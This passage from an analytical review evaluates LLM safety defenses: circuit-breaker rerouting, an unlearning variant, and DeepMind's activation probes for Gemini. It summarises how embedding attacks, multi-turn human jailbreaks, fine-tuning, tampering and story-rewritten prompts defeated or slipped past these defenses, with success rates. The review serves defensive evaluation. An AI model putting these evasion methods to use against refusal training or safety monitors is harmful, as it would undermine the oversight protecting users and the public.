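The suite's main gap is that none of the attacks was designed to defeat rerouting. Zou and colleagues called the attacks "unseen", meaning the model hadn't trained on them, which is a much weaker condition than being adaptive. They had also chosen their training settings using fixed attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set. The prefilling attack used a generic opening line, and they acknowledged that a line written for each request could work better.

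They didn't plant weaknesses to test the suite, but one experiment came close. They divided the harmful training data into six categories, trained a separate model on each, and tested every model on all six. Each model resisted attacks in its own category well. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, protected against attacks in the other categories better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. These models are much like mutants with a kind of harm left out of their training, and the tests evidently could detect some of the gaps. The experiment doesn't show whether the suite would detect a weakness in a particular layer or direction.

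### Three changes to one attack

The 9.6% success rate of the input-embedding attack should have looked suspicious. This attack adds extra vectors to the prompt and optimizes them with no limit on their size. According to Carlini and colleagues' checklist, an unlimited attack should nearly always succeed.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, noticed this and made three changes. They replaced the optimizer because the original was very sensitive to its step size. They started the search from a sentence asking the model to follow instructions instead of the original attack's row of "x" tokens, which often led the model to write the compliant opening and then a string of x's. Finally, they sampled an answer after every five steps, for 20 answers per request, and counted the request as broken if any answer was harmful.

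| Version of the attack | Rerouted Mistral 7B | Rerouted Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimizer and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 answers per request | 100% | 100% |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others, since 20 answers give the attack more chances to succeed and the judge more chances to make a mistake. Schwinn and Geisler read a sample of 20 answers and found one that the judge had wrongly marked as harmful, although other answers to the same request were harmful. In 20 answers that the judge had passed, they found three harmful ones. But the middle row doesn't depend on the extra answers, and it already shows that the original attack missed most of the failures it could have found.

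The same attack also succeeded every time on three models without rerouting. The result therefore shows that rerouting gives no protection against an attacker with unlimited control of the embeddings, but it doesn't show that chatbot users can break rerouting. Schwinn and Geisler called the attack unrealistically strong for proprietary models and recommended it as a sanity check.

### People with half an hour each

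*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested rerouting with an attack that any chatbot user could make. Experienced red-teamers chatted with the model over as many turns as they liked, without seeing its internals or writing the start of its answers. Each person had 30 minutes per request. If the first red-teamer got only a partial answer, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. An attack counted as a success only if the red-teamer, a reviewer and an automated judge all agreed that it had worked.

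On 240 HarmBench requests, people succeeded more often than six automated attacks combined, by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points, against three open defenses, including rerouting. They did even better against Cygnet, which combines rerouting with other controls on activations, succeeding 70.4% of the time. Every text attack in Zou and colleagues' evaluation had scored 0% on Cygnet. Cygnet had looked stronger than plain rerouting under automated attack, but it was weaker against people. Successful jailbreaks of the rerouted model took 13.9 minutes on average.

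Li and colleagues warned against comparing people directly with the automated attacks. People had several turns, three temperature settings and no limit on queries within their half hour, so the experiment can't separate the effect of multiple turns from that of human skill. Almost 92% of the successful jailbreaks across all the defenses took more than one turn. These fall outside Zou and colleagues' claim, which was about single-turn conversations, but they show that the claim was too narrow for a chatbot, where users can keep sending messages.

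The reinforcement-learning attack from Nasr and colleagues later broke rerouting on every test request. This evidence is harder to dismiss because the attack also works through text.

### The version trained to forget biology

The models above reroute harmful answers in general and are meant to refuse or break down when someone asks for help with a crime. In their tampering benchmark, Che and colleagues instead used the same training method to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn hazardous biology. It was one of eight methods they used for this.

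| | Score on hazardous biology |
|---|---|
| Original model, no attack | 0.70 |
| Unlearned model, no attack | 0.26 |
| Unlearned model, best text attack | 0.28 |
| Unlearned model, best tampering attack | 0.66 |

Before any attack, the unlearned model did hardly better than guessing. It kept nearly all its general ability and had the best combined score for forgetting and usefulness among the eight unlearning methods. The best text attack recovered 0.02 of the 0.44 points that training had removed (about 5%), while tampering recovered 0.40 (91%).

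The knowledge was probably still in the weights. For six of the eight methods, one gradient step on 64 harmless biology papers raised the score by over 25 percentage points, and that step can hardly have taught the models so much dangerous biology. The fine-tuning attacks took very little work. Che and colleagues say they used at most 16 steps, though their list of settings includes some with 25 and 50.

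The low text score may understate how much text attacks can recover. Li and colleagues had people question a model unlearned with RMU, a related method that pushes activations toward a random direction. The people had 240 hours in total and no expertise in biosecurity, yet their success rate on 43 biology questions was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. Nobody in that experiment attacked the rerouted version, but the result is a reason to doubt that Che and colleagues' five text attacks recovered nearly as much as text attacks can.

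Che and colleagues included the refusal version in a separate jailbreaking experiment. The attacks succeeded against it and all the other safety-trained models. Fine-tuning and Haize Labs' text attack were especially effective.

### How all the verdicts can be true

The most favorable result came from Jiang and colleagues' June 2026 audit of released models. The refusal version gave no harmful answers to 60 requests, whether the auditors attacked a middle layer, steered it or added random noise.

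| Test | Version | What the attacker could change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Refusal | Text, the start of the answer, embeddings or activations | 0% to 9.6% success |
| Schwinn and Geisler | Refusal | Embeddings, without limit | 100% success |
| Li and colleagues | Refusal | Text, over several turns | At least 19.6 points above six automated attacks combined |
| Che and colleagues | Unlearned | Text | Score rose from 0.26 to 0.28 |
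| Che and colleagues | Unlearned | Activations or weights | Score rose from 0.26 to 0.66 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Refusal | Activations at one middle layer, within a small budget | 0 failures in 60 |

These results don't contradict each other. A model can withstand every small change an attack tries at one layer and still fail when someone changes the embeddings without limit or patiently persuades it in conversation. The unlearned model's scores come from a different model and a different kind of test, so they can't be used to judge whether the refusal version resists jailbreaks, nor can the 60 refusals be used to judge whether the unlearned version has forgotten anything.

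The June audit's finding of no failures in 60 requests is also weaker evidence than it looks. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 4.9%, and it applies only to those attacks at that layer. Zou and colleagues' own steering attack had succeeded 8.7% of the time. If the audit's steering had been equally strong, the chance of no successes in 60 tries would have been about 0.4%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. A better explanation is that Zou and colleagues' attack steered ten layers at once, while the audit's steered only one.

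The audit's latent attack also aimed for a compliant opening, which is a poor target for a rerouted model. Jiang and colleagues didn't fine-tune the released models, although fine-tuning was one of their main tests for the models they built. Their uncensored comparison model, Dolphin, gave harmful answers to 73% of requests without any attack, so this result mostly confirms that the judge could recognize harm. It doesn't show that the attack could have found a weakness in a rerouted model.

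The results from people and from reinforcement learning matter most for a chatbot, and they refute any broad claim that rerouting prevents harmful answers. If anyone can download the model, fine-tuning defeats both versions. Only a narrow claim about small changes to activations at one layer still holds.

### A probe that has to read a million tokens

Zou and colleagues also tried probes as an alternative to rerouting. On Llama 3, harmful answers got past a linear probe 9.0% of the time and past rerouting 3.1% of the time, averaged over direct requests and four attacks. The false-alarm rates were similar. They pointed out that the test was easy for the probe because the attackers didn't know about it.

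Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind faced a different problem. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and a harmful request can take up a tiny part of one. Suppose 900,000 harmless tokens each score −1 and 100 harmful tokens each score 10. The average score is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the harmful request.

The probe they selected therefore looks at short windows. If token *j* has the score vⱼ and a learned weight αⱼ, the probe's output is

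max over t of (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ), with j running from t − 9 to t.

This is the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. In the example it would be 10, no matter how much harmless text surrounds the request. The real probe does this with ten separate sets of weights.

The claim is clearer than the one for rerouting. The probe is applied to prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, not to the answers, and is meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, including in kinds of text it wasn't trained on. Kramár and colleagues also state how they weigh errors when they choose the threshold. A false alarm on ordinary text counts ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security question. They explicitly don't claim to have greatly reduced the success of adaptive attacks.

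One gap is that these results are for a research probe. The findings informed Google's production probes, which may differ from it in design, training data or threshold.

### What the nine test sets reveal

The table gives error rates for the selected probe and two simpler ones. The last column shows Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier.

| Test set | Linear probe, averaged | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
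|---|---|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | | | |
| Short ordinary prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short harmless security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless multi-turn security conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| *Missed attacks* | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
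| Multi-turn attacks | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

This test is well designed in several ways. No prompt appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The long prompts, known jailbreaks and rewritten attacks appear only in the final test, so the probe wasn't trained on them and the developers couldn't use them to set the threshold. In the long prompts, the harmful request can come at the start, at the end, or just before the last block of code. Reporting separate rates for each set also shows weaknesses that a single score would hide. The selected probe missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks, although its overall weighted error is 2.6%.

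The tests contain no deliberately planted weaknesses, as mutation testing would, but the simpler probes happen to serve a similar purpose. On the short attacks, the attention probe misses 10.0% and the selected probe 8.6%, a gap that chance could easily produce. On the long attacks, the attention probe misses 87.9% and the selected probe 3.0%. This is direct evidence that the long tests can find the fault they were written to find. There is no similar evidence that the tests can find subtler faults, such as a forgotten kind of cyberattack.

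Some of the sets are small. Every rate for the harmless multi-turn conversations is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests there were only 61 of them. The selected probe's 11.5% false-alarm rate would then mean seven false alarms, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 22%. Kramár and colleagues warn that the error bars on their overall comparisons are wide. They trained each probe with 100 random seeds and kept the seed that did best on the validation data, which is a fair procedure. But they chose the selected probe's design after seeing test results, so its figures may slightly overstate its performance.

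The evaluation also covered the combined system, which many developers neglect to test. Sending the least certain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. This result came from trying different thresholds on the test data, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### How hard the attackers tried

The known jailbreaks are a weak attack on this probe. Kramár and colleagues made them by applying published tricks, such as adding a suffix, to the short attacks. The selected probe missed 8.6% of the short attacks without these tricks and only 2.4% with them. The tricks made the attacks easier to catch, perhaps because the additions look suspicious, so the 2.4% miss rate is a poor guide to how the probe would handle a new jailbreak.

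The rewritten attacks are better. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each request into a story, and an automated rater checked that the model's answer was harmful. Kramár and colleagues call this set "adaptive red teaming", but it isn't adaptive in the sense used here, because each story comes from a single attempt with no feedback. They had first built a more complicated method, based on PAIR, that repeatedly revised its prompts according to the results, but it did no better than the single attempt, to within statistical error.

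That is a warning sign, because an attack that learns from its failures should beat one that doesn't. The revising method may have made poor use of the feedback. Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI attacked their own model, Beam, with PAIR and with an agent that can go back to an earlier point in the conversation, change what the model's tools return and try another approach. The agent achieved half of 100 harmful objectives within 30 queries each, while PAIR needed 131. After 256 queries, the agent had achieved 84% and PAIR 54%. These attacks targeted a different model and used capabilities that an ordinary user lacks, but they suggest that a lack of improvement with PAIR doesn't mean attacks have reached their limit.

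The probe failed often, and a stronger attack could only make that result worse, so a weak attack is a less serious problem here than it would be if the probe had passed. If story rewrites of the same request succeeded or failed independently, an attacker who tried three would get at least one past the probe 81% of the time. The weighted error doesn't account for repeated attempts.

This leaves hardly any null result to interpret. A few other probes in the study did record zero misses, and they show why the claim should include the false-alarm rate. One missed none of the long attacks and only 3.9% of the stories, but it flagged 44% of long ordinary prompts, too many for any company to deploy it.

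### Verdicts

| Question | Rerouting, refusal version | Probes for Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developers state the claim? | Partly. They limited it to harmful answers in single-turn conversations but gave no failure rate that would refute it. | Mostly. They named the input, the harm and the cost of each error, and excluded adaptive attacks. They didn't account for repeated attempts. |
| What did the tests cover? | Nine attacks on text models, plus images and tools. They left out multi-turn conversations. | Nine sets of prompts with separate error rates, including long and multi-turn text. They left out the model's answers. |
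| Did they plant weaknesses? | Not to test the suite. Models trained on one category of harm came close. | Not deliberately. Weaker probes showed that the long tests work. |
| Did they test the attack? | Partly. They ran it on undefended models but missed the warning from the unlimited embedding attack. | Partly. They checked that rewritten attacks produced harm. A method that used feedback did no better than a single attempt. |
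| Which search did they use? | Standard attacks, none designed for rerouting. Other researchers later supplied stronger ones. | Fixed prompts, published jailbreaks and single-attempt rewrites. |
| What does a lack of failures bound? | Very little in the original tests. In the 2026 audit, at most 4.9% failures for small changes at one layer. | Nothing for the selected probe, which missed attacks in every set. |
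| Does the record support the claim? | No for chatbot users or anyone who can fine-tune the model. Only the narrow claim about small activation changes survives. | Yes for handling long prompts. No for determined attackers, as the developers say themselves. |
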